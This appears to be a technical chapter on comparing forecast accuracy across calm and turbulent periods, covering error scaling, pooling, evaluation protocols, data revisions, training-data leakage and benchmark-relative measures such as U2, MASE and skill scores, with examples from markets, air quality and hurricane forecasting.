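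Forecast errors can grow in a turbulent period even when the series becomes more predictable relative to its variance. In *Beyond Model Ranking*, Feng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) define intrinsic predictability as 1 minus the ratio of the lowest achievable MSE to the variance of the outcomes. Suppose the predictable part of a series has a variance of 1 in a calm period and 27 in a turbulent one, with unpredictable variances of 1 and 9 as before. Predictability then rises from 50% to 75%, although the best possible RMSE triples.

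### When the series itself gets larger

If a series grows tenfold and the percentage errors stay the same, RMSE and MAE also grow tenfold, and MSE grows a hundredfold. A forecast that misses by 5% is off by 5 when the outcome is 100 and by 50 when it is 1,000.

Asset prices can rise severalfold within a few years, and the same percentage error is then larger in dollars. Vancsura's doctoral dissertation, *The Role of Machine Learning Models in Forecasting Economic and Stock Market* (2025), gives Bitcoin's average price as $3,649 for January 2016 to June 2018 and $30,777 for January 2020 to June 2022. A 5% error at those averages is $182 in the first period and $1,539 in the second. The euro's average price hardly changed, from $1.14 to $1.15, so raw errors are much easier to compare across the two periods for the euro than for Bitcoin.

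Percentage errors remove this effect by dividing each error by the outcome. Logarithms do much the same, because the difference between two logs depends only on the ratio of the numbers:

log y − log f = log (y/f).

Multiplying both y and f by ten leaves the log error unchanged. For small errors, it is close to the percentage error divided by 100.

Percentage errors and log errors differ when errors are large, and this can affect a comparison between rising and falling markets. If the price rises from 100 to 150, a no-change forecast misses by 50, which is 33% of the outcome. If the price falls from 150 to 100, the forecast also misses by 50, but that is 50% of the outcome. The log error has a size of 0.41 in both cases. A period of falling prices can therefore have a higher mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) than a period of rising prices with moves of the same size.

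Forecasting in logs can add a bias that is negligible in calm periods but noticeable in turbulent ones. If a forecaster predicts the mean of the log price and converts it back to dollars, the result is usually below the mean price. When log errors are normal with a standard deviation of 0.1, the mean price is only 0.5% above the converted forecast, but with a standard deviation of 0.5 it is 13% above.

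Neither method works for every series. In April 2020 the price of a crude oil futures contract fell to −$37.63, and negative numbers have no ordinary logarithm. A forecast of $18 for that day would have missed by $55.63, or 148% of the price ignoring the minus sign. The same miss at a price of $1 would have been 5,563%. Percentage errors, like the relative-change version of U2, are therefore a poor choice for series that are often close to zero, such as inflation and growth rates.

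Dividing by the level also assumes that errors grow in proportion to it. If a series has errors of about 2 units whether its level is 20 or 200, its percentage error falls from 10% to 1% as the level rises, even though the model is no better. Errors in forecasts of counts grow with the level, but less than proportionally. In the earlier example of shop sales, the ideal forecaster's RMSE was five times as large at the higher average, but it fell from 50% of the average to 10%. A forecaster should therefore check how errors have varied with the level in the past before deciding what to divide by.

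### How a few turbulent months dominate an average

Pooling the periods into one score doesn't solve the problem, because the turbulent months dominate the score, as the 12 crisis months did in the earlier example. The effect can be much stronger than in that example. Suppose a model's errors have a size of 1 in each of 90 calm months and 10 in each of 10 turbulent months.

| | 90 calm months | 10 turbulent months | Turbulent share |
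|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared errors | 90 | 1,000 | 92% |
| Sum of absolute errors | 90 | 100 | 53% |

The pooled RMSE is 3.30 and the pooled MAE is 1.90. Halving the errors in all 90 calm months lowers RMSE by only 3%, while reducing the errors in the 10 turbulent months by 5% lowers it by almost 5%. The ranking reverses under MAE, which falls by 24% with the calm-month improvement and by less than 3% with the turbulent-month one.

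Citing earlier research, Siliverstovs (2021) warns in *The Bewildering Effects of COVID-19 and Other Recessions on Forecast Accuracy Measurements* that ranking models of economic growth by their average performance over recessions and expansions together typically gives a biased view of how well they predict. He expected the huge swings in growth during the pandemic to make the bias worse, and recommends analysing recessions and expansions separately.

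A pooled score can be the right one to use, because it estimates the average loss a user would face if the future contained the same mix of calm and turbulent months. But that mix can decide which model ranks higher. Suppose a second model has errors of 1.2 in calm months and 9.5 in turbulent months. Its pooled RMSE is 3.21, lower than the 3.30 of the model above. If turbulent months made up less than about 4% of the record instead of 10%, the first model would have the lower RMSE, even with both models unchanged.

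Scoring calm and turbulent periods separately avoids this dependence on the mix, but comparing the two scores still means comparing periods of different difficulty.

### Neural networks in calm markets and crises

*Volatility-Sensitive Forecasting* (Vancsura, Tatay and Bareith, 2026) illustrates how easily the difficulty of forecasting a period can be confused with the quality of the model. It examines whether neural networks forecast less accurately in turbulent markets, using shares, commodities, cryptocurrencies and currencies in 2016–2018, 2018–2020 and 2020–2022. It finds that forecast errors rise with volatility, and concludes that predictive performance tends to deteriorate in turbulence, by an amount that depends on the type of network.

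Vancsura's dissertation covers the same periods and asset classes and gives detailed results. He tests six recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, on 12 assets. In the simpler version of the experiment, a network uses the previous 50 daily closing prices to predict the next one. He measures accuracy with MAPE, which avoids the scale problem with Bitcoin. To measure volatility, he removes the trend and any seasonal pattern from each price series and divides the standard deviation of the remainder by the average price.

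Twelve assets over three periods give 36 pairs of relative volatility and MAPE. In a regression across these pairs, MAPE is 1.29 percentage points higher for each additional percentage point of relative volatility. Volatility accounts for 76% of the variation in MAPE.

This is strong evidence that the networks made larger errors on more volatile assets, but even the best possible model would produce the same pattern if daily price changes are unpredictable. Its forecast for tomorrow would be roughly today's price, and the percentage error of that forecast grows with the size of the daily moves. The upward slope therefore doesn't show that volatility made the networks worse at forecasting. To show that, one would have to know how much of the extra error was avoidable.

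The slopes for the individual periods make the conclusion about deterioration harder to defend:

| Network | Calm (2018) | Covid-19 (2020) | War in Ukraine (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 2.42 | 1.16 | 1.86 |
| LSTM | 2.92 | 0.96 | 1.40 |
| GRU | 1.53 | 0.85 | 1.15 |
| LSTM-GRU | 2.13 | 0.98 | 1.54 |
| RNN-LSTM | 2.30 | 0.98 | 1.97 |
| RNN-GRU | 1.82 | 0.94 | 1.60 |

For all six networks, errors rose most steeply with volatility in the calm period and least steeply during the pandemic. If relative volatility were a perfect measure of forecasting difficulty, the networks would seem to have performed worst on volatile assets when markets were calm.

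That reading has problems too. Each slope comes from only 12 assets, so the most volatile ones largely determine it. In the calm period these were cryptocurrencies. Litecoin had a relative volatility of 4.3% and an average MAPE of 11.0%, about 2.5 times its volatility. In 2020 the extreme case was crude oil, with a relative volatility of 10.1% and a MAPE of 10.2%. The difference between the slopes may therefore reflect the particular behavior of cryptocurrencies and oil more than the effect of calm or crisis. Bitcoin's price rose from $364 to over $19,000 within the "calm" period, and a network trained mostly on low prices may forecast high ones badly. Calm markets would not be the cause of that weakness in the model.

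The volatility measure also differs from the unpredictable variance in the formula above. A price can drift several percent away from its trend over a few weeks while moving only slightly each day. This drift raises measured volatility, although the errors of a one-day forecast could still be small. The periods also overlap, so the data for both crises include the negative oil price of April 2020.

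The study's comparison between networks is more informative, because they all faced the same prices. Over the three periods together, the slope is 0.92 for the GRU network and 1.49 for the plain RNN, and greater difficulty alone cannot explain why the RNN's errors grew faster. Judging whether either network forecast well in a crisis would also require the errors of a simple benchmark on the same dates, which these regressions do not include.

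### Difficulty can change within one test set

The difficulty of forecasting can vary a lot within a calm period or a crisis, so Feng and colleagues try to estimate it separately for every forecast. They measure how closely the fluctuations in the stretch of history that a model sees are related, at each frequency, to those in the stretch it has to predict. From this they estimate the lowest MSE that a simple linear rule could achieve, adding a penalty if the average level differs between the two stretches.

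Feng and colleagues compared this estimate with the actual errors of five forecasting models on several public datasets. The correlation was usually about 0.8 or higher, even though the models ranged from a simple linear one to large neural networks. In one series from ETTh1, an hourly electricity dataset, the predictable share of the variation rose and fell during the test set. When it dropped, or when the predictable patterns moved to different frequencies, the errors of two very different models rose sharply. The researchers call this "predictability drift".

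If unrelated models get worse at the same time, it is more likely that the series became harder to forecast than that all the models failed at once. However, models that learned from the same old data may share a weakness. The high correlations are also somewhat weaker evidence than they appear, because the difficulty estimate uses the actual outcomes, so a sudden jump that nobody expected raises both the estimate and every model's error.

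The estimate is also not a true minimum. On ECL, another electricity dataset, the estimate was 0.239 for forecasts of the next 96 hours, but the five models had an average MSE of 0.166. Models can achieve a lower MSE than the estimate by using related series, nonlinear patterns or regularities they learned in training. The estimate is therefore better used as an index of difficulty than subtracted from a model's MSE to calculate avoidable error.

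Drift in difficulty can also change which model has the lower error. On ETTh1, at the 96-hour horizon, all five models had an MSE between 0.38 and 0.39. Feng and colleagues grouped the forecasts by estimated predictability. In one series, the neural network TimesNet had lower errors on the hard cases, while the linear model DLinear matched and sometimes beat it on the easy ones. A sub-period of that series with more easy cases would favour DLinear. The difference between the models is real, but it depends on the type of case, not on the period. Since the grouping uses the outcomes, a forecaster could not have used it to choose a model in advance.

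### More data, older models and different rules

The forecaster's circumstances, as well as the series, can differ between periods, often simply because one period comes later.

Forecasters often refit a model regularly on all the data available so far, so later forecasts come from a longer estimation sample. In a stable linear regression with k coefficients, n observations and error variance σ², uncertainty in the coefficients adds roughly σ²k/n to the expected squared error. With ten coefficients and σ = 1, RMSE is about 1.05 after 100 observations and 1.01 after 400. The longer sample therefore makes RMSE 3–4% lower in the later period, even if the series behaves the same way. Using a fixed number of recent observations keeps the sample size equal but discards older data that might have been useful.

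If the forecaster fits the model only once, the later period may be at a disadvantage instead. Suppose the model forecasts a constant mean, but the true mean rises by 0.1 every month after fitting. With σ = 1, RMSE is 1.24 over the first 12 months and 2.13 over the next 12. RMSE rises because more time has passed since the model was fitted, but someone who splits the record after a year might conclude that the model suits the first year better.

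An air-quality study shows how much such choices can matter. In *Rolling-Origin Validation Reverses Model Rankings in Multi-Step PM10 Forecasting*, García Crespi, Yubero Funes and Alfosea Simón (2026) studied daily levels of PM10, a type of particle pollution, at one station in Elche, Spain. They fitted XGBoost, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, on data from 2017–2022 and scored it on 2023. Its errors were 23–30% lower than those of a no-change forecast at every horizon from one to seven days.

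García Crespi and colleagues then refitted XGBoost every month and scored it over 2020–2023. At the one-day horizon, its errors were now on average 19% larger than those of the no-change forecast, and it failed to beat that forecast in 34 of 47 months. SARIMA, a standard statistical model for seasonal series, beat XGBoost at every horizon. They conclude that the evaluation protocol, meaning the rules for fitting and scoring the models, reversed the ranking.

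The design doesn't isolate the effect of the protocol, though, because the scored dates also changed, from one year in the first test to four in the second. The early forecasts in the second test also came from much shorter training samples, and the station had data for only about half the days of 2017. Only the second test included SARIMA, so how it would have ranked in the first is unknown.

Averaging monthly percentages can also change the result by itself. Suppose a no-change forecast has an MAE of 1 in one month and 10 in the next, while a model has 2 and 7. The model's MAE is 100% higher in the first month and 30% lower in the second, which averages to 35% higher. Over the two months together, the model's MAE is 18% lower than the no-change forecast's.

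Monahan and da Silva (2026), in *Quantifying Protocol-Induced Uncertainty in Comparative Predictive-Model Evaluation*, ran a better-controlled version at 425 stations in Europe and 365 in the United States. They compared the no-change forecast, SARIMA and XGBoost at horizons of one to seven days. They fitted each model once under one protocol and refitted it monthly under the other, and scored both protocols on the same dates. The winner changed between protocols on at least four of the seven horizons at 35.3% of the European stations and 31.5% of the American ones. It did not change at the Elche station, so the different dates plausibly explain part of the original reversal.

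The age of the fitted model explained little of the difference in rankings between protocols. Under the first protocol, the training data at a typical European station ended about 637 days before the test began. When Monahan and da Silva extended the training data up to the start of the test, the rankings differed by almost as much as before. Smaller choices had less effect; moving the monthly refitting by 15 days, for example, changed the winner at 4.9% of European stations.

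Many of these comparisons were close. Each station has only about 24 forecasts per horizon, and a formal test found a clear difference in accuracy at just 83 of the 425 European stations. The rankings were less stable where the models performed similarly. When the best-scoring model changes with the protocol, the evidence is therefore often too weak to choose between the models.

They measured changes in ranking on a scale from 0 (identical) to 2 (completely reversed). The two protocols' rankings differed by 0.80 on average in Europe. When the refitting dates moved by 15 days but the scored dates stayed the same, the rankings differed by 0.23. In an earlier version of this check, the scored dates moved too, and the difference was 0.72. Scoring the models on different dates therefore reordered them almost as much as changing the protocol did. A forecaster comparing sub-periods should expect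 some reordering, and possibly a new best model, even if neither the models nor the series has changed.

### Revised outcomes and mixed horizons

Statistical agencies revise figures such as economic growth as more information arrives, which can change the errors of forecasts already scored. *ForeComp* (Shin and Schor, 2026) reproduces an earlier evaluation of the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a long-running survey of US economists. The survey's forecasts of current-quarter output growth in 1985–2007 have an RMSE of 1.40 against the first published figures and 1.69 against the figures published a quarter later. Both calculations use the same forecasts, except that the second includes one extra quarter.

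Revisions can raise RMSE by about a fifth even when the forecasts are no worse. If a forecaster downloads the latest version of a series, the older outcomes have usually been revised many times and the newest ones rarely or never, so forecasts in the two sub-periods are not scored against the same kind of figure. Scoring every forecast against, say, the first published figure removes this difference. Dividing by a benchmark's error may not. In the same survey, using the later figures raised the ratio of the RMSE to that of a no-change forecast from 0.68 to 0.78.

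Revised data may also make a model's earlier errors look smaller than they would have been in real use. If a forecaster tests the model on past dates using today's figures as inputs, the model has information that nobody had at the time.

A change in the mix of forecast horizons can also change the RMSE. Against the first published figures, the survey's RMSE rises from 1.40 for the current quarter to 1.80 for three quarters ahead. If 90% of the forecasts in one sub-period are for the current quarter and the rest are for three quarters ahead, the combined RMSE is 1.45. With an even split, it is 1.61. The mix can change without any deliberate choice, because the first outcomes in a record have only short-horizon forecasts. Nobody was yet making forecasts for them several quarters earlier. It is safer to compare each horizon separately.

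### Pretrained models that may have seen the answers

Pretrained models make it harder to know whether two sub-periods are comparable. A developer trains such a model on a large collection of series or text, and forecasters then apply it to new series with little or no further fitting. If the training data run to the end of 2023, a "forecast" for 2020 is not out-of-sample, even if the forecaster supplies only data up to 2019. The model may have learned the outcome itself, or learned about the pandemic from other series.

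Even partial memory of the outcomes can visibly lower a model's RMSE. In the earlier example, the model's RMSE in the calm period was 1.12, and the lowest possible without memory was 1.00. If the model reproduced a fifth of the outcomes exactly from memory and forecast the rest as before, its RMSE would fall to √(0.8 × 1.25) = 1.00, matching that minimum. With more memory, its RMSE would fall below the minimum.

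A sub-period before the end of the training data can therefore look easier than one after it, and a forecaster could mistake the difference for a change in market conditions. The safest comparison uses only sub-periods that begin after the training data end. A recent model may then have a short record, but including older dates would increase the number of errors measured without adding evidence of how well the model forecasts.

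## Does dividing by a benchmark's error make periods comparable?

Dividing a model's error by a benchmark's error on the same dates makes periods comparable when harder dates raise both errors in the same proportion. The ratio then changes only if the model gets better or worse. Forecasters often use this ratio to allow for differences in difficulty between periods, but harder dates often raise one error proportionally more than the other.

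### Ratios, skill scores and scaled errors

Relative RMSE is the model's RMSE divided by the benchmark's, and relative MAE is the same ratio of MAEs. If the benchmark is the no-change forecast, relative RMSE is U2. In *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods*, Armstrong and Collopy present U2 as a way to allow for the amount of change in a series, since large changes make forecasting harder. They find the no-change forecast an attractive benchmark because it is simple and easy to interpret.

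A skill score expresses the same comparison as a percentage:

skill = 100 × (benchmark's error − model's error) / benchmark's error.

A relative RMSE of 0.8 gives a skill score of 20% if the score is calculated from RMSE, or 36% if it is calculated from MSE, so skill scores are comparable only if they are based on the same error measure.

Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, defines skill more generally as the improvement over the benchmark divided by the improvement a perfect forecast would bring. For RMSE and MAE, a perfect score is zero, which gives the formula above. Wheatcroft objects that a perfect score is usually out of reach because some uncertainty is beyond the forecaster's control. A skill of 20% could therefore be the best achievable in one period and poor in another.

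The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) uses a different denominator. Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed dividing the errors by the MAE of one-step no-change forecasts in the training data:

MASE = MAE of the forecasts / MAE of no-change forecasts in the training data.

MASE was designed to work for almost any series. It was tested on a series from a forecasting competition, the monthly returns on Disney shares, and the sales of a lubricant. Zeros and repeated values made many of the usual measures infinite or undefined, and MASE was the only one that could be used for all three.

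MASE makes different series comparable, but it doesn't adjust for a change in difficulty within one series. Franses (2015), in *A note on the Mean Absolute Scaled Error*, recommends it for formal tests of accuracy partly because it divides all the errors by the same number. For the same reason, a crisis that triples MAE also triples MASE:

| | Calm | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Model's MAE | 0.8 | 2.4 |
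| No-change MAE on the same dates | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| No-change MAE in the training data | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Relative MAE | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| MASE | 0.8 | 2.4 |

Updating the training data can make MASE even less comparable across periods. Suppose the forecaster refits the model after the crisis, on 60 calm months and 12 crisis months. The denominator is now (60 × 1 + 12 × 3)/72, or 1.33. If calm returns and the model's MAE is 0.8 again, its MASE is 0.6, so the model seems to have improved since the first calm period. Hewamalage et al. warn that after a structural break (a sudden and lasting change in a series), benchmark errors from the training data may not represent those in the test period.

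### What the division removes

Dividing one error by another removes the units. Estima's manual for the RATS software lists this as an advantage of U2, which it says is usually between 0.8 and 1.0 for interest rates, while RMSE varies with the term of the loan. Unlike U1, U2 also doesn't depend on where the scale's zero is.

Dividing by the benchmark's error also removes the effect of a change in volatility that scales both errors equally. If every movement in a series becomes three times as large and the forecasts scale up with it, the model's RMSE and the benchmark's both triple, and the ratio stays the same.

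In practice, the unpredictable part of a series may grow while the predictable part doesn't. Recall that expected squared error is the unpredictable variance σ² plus the forecast's squared distance from the best possible forecast. If that distance is m for the model and b for the benchmark,

relative MSE = (σ² + m) / (σ² + b).

As σ² rises, this ratio approaches 1, whatever m and b are. With m = 0.25 and b = 1:

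| | Calm (σ² = 1) | Turbulent (σ² = 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Model's MSE | 1.25 | 9.25 |
| Benchmark's MSE | 2.00 | 10.00 |
| Difference in MSE | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Relative RMSE | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| Skill (RMSE) | 21% | 4% |

The model's skill falls from 21% to 4%, although both forecasts are exactly as far from the best one as before. The model's advantage in MSE is also the same, but a reader who saw only the skill scores could easily conclude that the model stopped working in turbulence. Wheatcroft prefers differences to skill scores, partly because a difference between average scores has no bias in small samples. However, a difference in MSE depends on the scale of the series, which is the problem that division was meant to solve.

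Skill scores are biased in small samples, which can matter when sub-periods have different lengths. Wheatcroft considers two equally accurate forecasts with independent normal errors. The true skill is zero, but the average MSE skill score over N forecasts is 1 − N/(N − 2), which is −20% for 12 forecasts and about −2% for 120. The bias arises because the benchmark's MSE is sometimes low by chance, and dividing by a small number makes the score very negative. Real models and benchmarks usually miss in the same direction, which reduces the bias. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, it is about −7% for 12 forecasts. A short crisis can therefore have a slightly lower average skill score than a long calm period even when true skill is the same in both.

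### Why U2 depends on persistence

U2 can also change when volatility and forecast quality stay the same, because its benchmark, the no-change forecast, works well when a series tends to stay near its last value and badly when it quickly returns to its mean. The first-order autoregression, one of the simplest time-series models, shows how much this matters.

Let y be the series measured from its mean. In a first-order autoregression,

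yₜ = φyₜ₋₁ + eₜ,

where φ is a constant between −1 and 1, and the shocks e are independent with mean zero and variance σ². A value of φ near 1 means that the effect of a shock lasts a long time. The series is stationary, so its variance v doesn't change over time. It must satisfy v = φ²v + σ², which gives v = σ²/(1 − φ²).

The best one-step forecast is φyₜ₋₁. Its error is eₜ, and its MSE is σ². The no-change forecast is yₜ₋₁, and its error is

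yₜ − yₜ₋₁ = eₜ − (1 − φ)yₜ₋₁.

The new shock is independent of the previous value, so the variances of the two terms add up:

no-change MSE = σ² + (1 − φ)²σ²/(1 − φ²) = σ² + σ²(1 − φ)/(1 + φ) = 2σ²/(1 + φ).

Dividing the best forecast's MSE by this and taking the square root gives

U2 = √((1 + φ)/2).

Dividing by the benchmark's error cancels the volatility σ but not φ. Suppose σ is 1 in both periods, φ is 0.9 in one and 0.2 in the other, and the forecaster always makes the best possible forecast. The table also includes a benchmark that always forecasts the mean and has an RMSE of σ/√(1 − φ²).

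| | φ = 0.9 | φ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE of the best forecast | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RMSE of no change | 1.03 | 1.29 |
| RMSE of always forecasting the mean | 2.29 | 1.02 |
| U2 of the best forecast | 0.975 | 0.775 |
| Its relative RMSE against the mean | 0.436 | 0.980 |

U2 falls from 0.975 to 0.775 because the no-change forecast gets worse, while the best forecast is as accurate as before. With the mean as the benchmark, the forecasts instead look far better in the first period. Both ratios are correct, but neither changes because the forecasts got better or worse.

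A poor forecast can also have a low U2. Always forecasting the mean gives a U2 of 0.79 in the second period, well below the 0.975 of the best possible forecast in the first. A U2 of 0.95 may be good for a very persistent series, such as many interest rates, but weak for a series in which the effects of shocks fade quickly.

The horizon has a similar effect. For forecasts h steps ahead, the same reasoning gives U2 = √((1 + φʰ)/2). With φ = 0.9, the best forecast's U2 falls from 0.975 one step ahead to 0.80 twelve steps ahead, while its RMSE rises from 1.00 to 2.20. A sub-period with more long-horizon forecasts than another could therefore have a lower pooled U2 despite larger errors.

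### A hurricane season with large errors and high skill

Dividing by a benchmark's error can still be very useful, as the US National Hurricane Center's record shows. Every six hours, the Center forecasts a storm's track and intensity (its maximum sustained wind) up to 120 hours ahead. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) evaluates the forecasts for the 2025 season.

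The benchmark for intensity, Decay-SHIFOR5, is a statistical model that uses a storm's recent behavior and the typical behavior of past storms, and allows for weakening over land. The errors below are mean absolute errors in knots for the Atlantic, and the skill scores use the formula above.

| Hours ahead | Official error, 2025 | Benchmark error, 2025 | Skill, 2025 | Official error, 2020–24 | Benchmark error, 2020–24 | Skill, 2020–24 |
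|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 9.2 | 13.3 | 31% | 7.3 | 10.6 | 31% |
| 48 | 13.7 | 23.1 | 41% | 10.0 | 16.5 | 39% |
| 60 | 15.1 | 28.2 | 46% | 10.5 | 17.9 | 41% |
| 72 | 15.8 | 31.6 | 50% | 10.9 | 19.2 | 43% |
| 96 | 17.5 | 35.4 | 51% | 12.4 | 21.4 | 42% |
| 120 | 20.4 | 37.8 | 46% | 13.6 | 19.9 | 32% |

The Center's skill stayed close to its record, even though the official errors from 60 to 120 hours ahead were 40–50% above the average for the previous five years. Judged by MAE alone, the forecasters had a bad season, but the benchmark's errors rose even more, by 90% at 120 hours.

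The Center also missed its government target of 10 knots for 48-hour error, with an error of 13.7 knots. Cangialosi and colleagues attribute this mainly to an unusually high share of rapid intensification, in which a storm's winds increase by at least 30 knots within 24 hours. Skill at 48 hours was slightly above its five-year average, so a target based on raw error penalized the forecasters for a difficult season.

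The 2025 figures clearly show that the season was difficult, but the rise in skill is weaker evidence that the forecasters improved. A benchmark built on typical storms is likely to do especially badly when storms intensify rapidly. Suppose the official forecast's error is always 10 knots in ordinary cases and 25 knots in cases of rapid intensification, while the benchmark's error is 15 and 60 knots. If rapid cases make up 10% of the forecasts, skill is 41%. If they make up 25%, skill is 48%, although the forecasters are no better at either kind of case.

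In the eastern Pacific, 2025 was an easier season to forecast. The benchmark for track forecasts is CLIPER5, which relies on a storm's recent behavior and past storms, without using any information about the current state of the atmosphere. The errors are average distances in nautical miles.

| Hours ahead | Official error, 2025 | Benchmark error, 2025 | Skill, 2025 | Official error, 2020–24 | Benchmark error, 2020–24 | Skill, 2020–24 |
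|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 18.6 | 32.4 | 43% | 22.4 | 38.2 | 41% |
| 24 | 27.7 | 69.3 | 60% | 33.6 | 75.3 | 55% |
| 72 | 54.3 | 222.7 | 76% | 79.4 | 251.9 | 68% |
| 120 | 100.2 | 419.0 | 76% | 135.2 | 422.7 | 68% |

The official forecasts set accuracy records from 24 to 120 hours ahead, but easier storms account for part of this. If the official errors had fallen by the same percentage as the benchmark's, the 12-hour error would have been 19.0 miles, close to the actual 18.6. The 72-hour error would have been 70.2 miles, well above the actual 54.3. Easier storms could therefore explain nearly all of the improvement at 12 hours but much less of it at 72.

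### Does the benchmark really measure difficulty?

These adjustments work only as well as the benchmark tracks forecast difficulty. Critics have argued that the Center's two benchmarks do this poorly and recommended using a consensus of several forecasting models instead. Cangialosi and colleagues reply with an unpublished study of 1990–2009, in which CLIPER5's errors explained 67% of the variance in the Center's annual average track error at 24 hours, 40% at 72 hours and 23% at 120 hours. For intensity, the benchmark explained 50–69% of the variance at all horizons.

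The 24-hour figure corresponds to a correlation of about 0.82 between the two errors, and the 120-hour figure to about 0.48, so at long horizons a change in the benchmark's track error is a rough guide to how hard a season was. Some of the unexplained variance may reflect real progress, because forecasters had better models by 2009 than in 1990 and a fixed benchmark can't account for that.

Cangialosi and colleagues consider the benchmarks imperfect but suitable for a season or longer, and probably less useful for a single storm. A crisis of a few months may be more like a single storm, since it often has one main cause. If the benchmark happens to do well in that one event, the model's skill will be low for reasons that may never recur.

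The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) uses a much more advanced reference. It upgrades its model regularly, so a change in error may come from the upgrade or the weather. To separate the two, it also evaluates forecasts from a system frozen at an older version. The current reference is ERA5, which combines a reconstruction of past weather with forecasts from a model version in regular use until November 2016.

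Haiden, Janousek and Hersbach, in *ERA5 aids in forecast performance monitoring*, checked how well the frozen system measures forecast difficulty. They calculated the daily RMSE of five-day temperature forecasts outside the tropics for the frozen system and the operational model, from June 2014 to October 2016. They subtracted the average error within each stretch between upgrades, so that improvements from upgrades wouldn't affect the result, and then correlated the daily errors. The frozen system's errors explained 88% of the day-to-day variance in the operational model's RMSE, compared with 80% for ERA-Interim, an older reference with a much coarser grid.

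This is good evidence that the frozen system's errors show which days are difficult to forecast. It is weaker evidence about slow changes over several years, because subtracting the averages removes some of them. Better observations may also improve the reference over time, even though its model is frozen, by giving it more accurate starting conditions. A skill score would then leave out the gain that both systems share.

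A benchmark's error can help show whether RMSE fell because forecasting improved or because the weather was easier to predict. *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average RMSE of six-day forecasts reached a new low in both hemispheres. In the southern hemisphere, the no-change forecast's error also fell slightly, so easier weather probably helped. In the northern hemisphere, the no-change forecast's error rose, so better forecasting is a more plausible explanation.

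For tropical cyclones, the three-day position error also reached a record low, just under 150 km, but relative to ERA5's error it had been roughly constant for several years. Haiden and colleagues attribute the record to storms that were easier to predict and to model upgrades from earlier years. Someone looking only at the raw error might have attributed the whole improvement to the latest upgrade.

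However, the more closely an advanced reference resembles the model, the more likely it is to share the model's weaknesses. If both fail on the same kind of storm, the ratio of their errors stays near its usual value, and the model's failure looks like the result of difficult weather. A simple benchmark is less likely to share those weaknesses, but it usually measures forecasting difficulty less well.

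### Skill that comes from mixing different climates

Some apparent skill comes from how a forecaster combines the data. Hamill and Juras demonstrate this in *Measuring forecast skill* (2006) with two imaginary islands where nobody can predict the weather. Daily temperatures vary randomly around a mean of α on one island and −α on the other, with a standard deviation of 1. Forecasters know each island's long-run distribution and draw their forecasts from it at random, so they should have no skill at predicting whether a day's temperature will be above zero.

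If α is 1, the temperature is above zero on 84% of days on the warm island and 16% on the cold one, and the forecasters assign roughly those probabilities. Across both islands, 50% of days are above zero. If that figure is the benchmark for both, the forecasters' skill is about 46% by the Brier score, which is the mean squared error of probability forecasts. This apparent skill grows as the islands become more different, and it vanishes if each island has its own benchmark.

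The same problem can occur when a benchmark uses the average of a whole record. Suppose inflation averages 8% in one sub-period and 2% in another of equal length, and varies around those averages with a standard deviation of 1. A forecaster who always predicts the current sub-period's average has an RMSE of 1. A benchmark that always predicts the whole-record average of 5% has an RMSE of √(1 + 3²), or 3.16. The forecaster's skill is 68% against this benchmark, but zero against one that uses each sub-period's own average.

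Whether the 68% is spurious depends on what people could have known at the time. Predicting the shift from 8% to 2% in advance would be a real achievement, but if anyone could see it after a few months, the benchmark should have adjusted too. A benchmark that uses the average of the last year or two is often a reasonable compromise.

Pooling can also give some cases far more weight than others. In another example from Hamill and Juras, the forecasts have no skill on one island and good skill on the other, where the event is much more common. They use the equitable threat score, which compares the number of correctly forecast events with the number expected by chance. The score is about 0 on the first island and 0.53 on the second, for a simple average of 0.27. The score for the pooled data is 0.50, because nearly all the correctly forecast events come from the second island.

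The effect was also large with real weather. Hamill and Juras scored forecasts of more than 5 mm of rain in a day over the United States, for January and February of 1979–2003. Pooling all locations gave a score of 0.415. When they grouped locations by how often such rain falls, scored each group separately and averaged the results, the score fell to about 0.28.

Hamill and Juras expect the same problem when a sample mixes different seasons or times of day, so it could affect a comparison between a sub-period with two winters and one summer and another with one winter and two summers. They recommend scoring each group of similar cases separately when there are enough cases. Another option is to define the event relative to local conditions, such as rainfall above the local median, so that it is equally common everywhere. They also suggest checking that a forecast with no skill scores zero,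 which is quick to do and would reveal the problem on the imaginary islands.

### What makes a benchmark suitable for comparing periods

A suitable benchmark follows the same rule in both periods and uses only information that the forecaster could have had. The Hurricane Center has two versions of its track benchmark. One uses the data available when the forecast was made, and the Center prefers it for judging official forecasts. The other uses a more accurate reconstruction of the storm's path, which gives it substantially lower errors. Switching versions between sub-periods would change the skill score even if the forecasts were equally good.

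The benchmark also has to cover exactly the same cases as the model. In 2025, forecasts from a Google DeepMind model were missing for the first two Atlantic storms. Cangialosi and colleagues used 135 forecasts to compare models at 48 hours. On these, the DeepMind model's average track error was 41.4 nautical miles, 7.8 less than the official forecast's 49.2. Comparing the model with the official error over the whole season, 53.4, would increase that difference to 12.0 without any change in the model's forecasts.

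The benchmark's error shouldn't be close to zero in either period. If a central bank holds an exchange rate almost fixed for a year, a no-change forecast might have an RMSE of 0.01. A model with an RMSE of 0.05 then has a U2 of 5, although its errors may be too small to matter. In *Forecast Error Measures*, Davydenko and Fildes (2016) warn that small benchmark errors create extreme ratios, which can dominate an average.

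They also show that averaging ratios favors the benchmark. Suppose a model's MAE is half the benchmark's in one sub-period and twice the benchmark's in another. The average ratio is (0.5 + 2)/2 = 1.25, so the model seems 25% worse. Dividing the benchmark's MAE by the model's instead also gives an average of 1.25, so the benchmark seems 25% worse. The geometric mean is √(0.5 × 2) = 1 in both cases.

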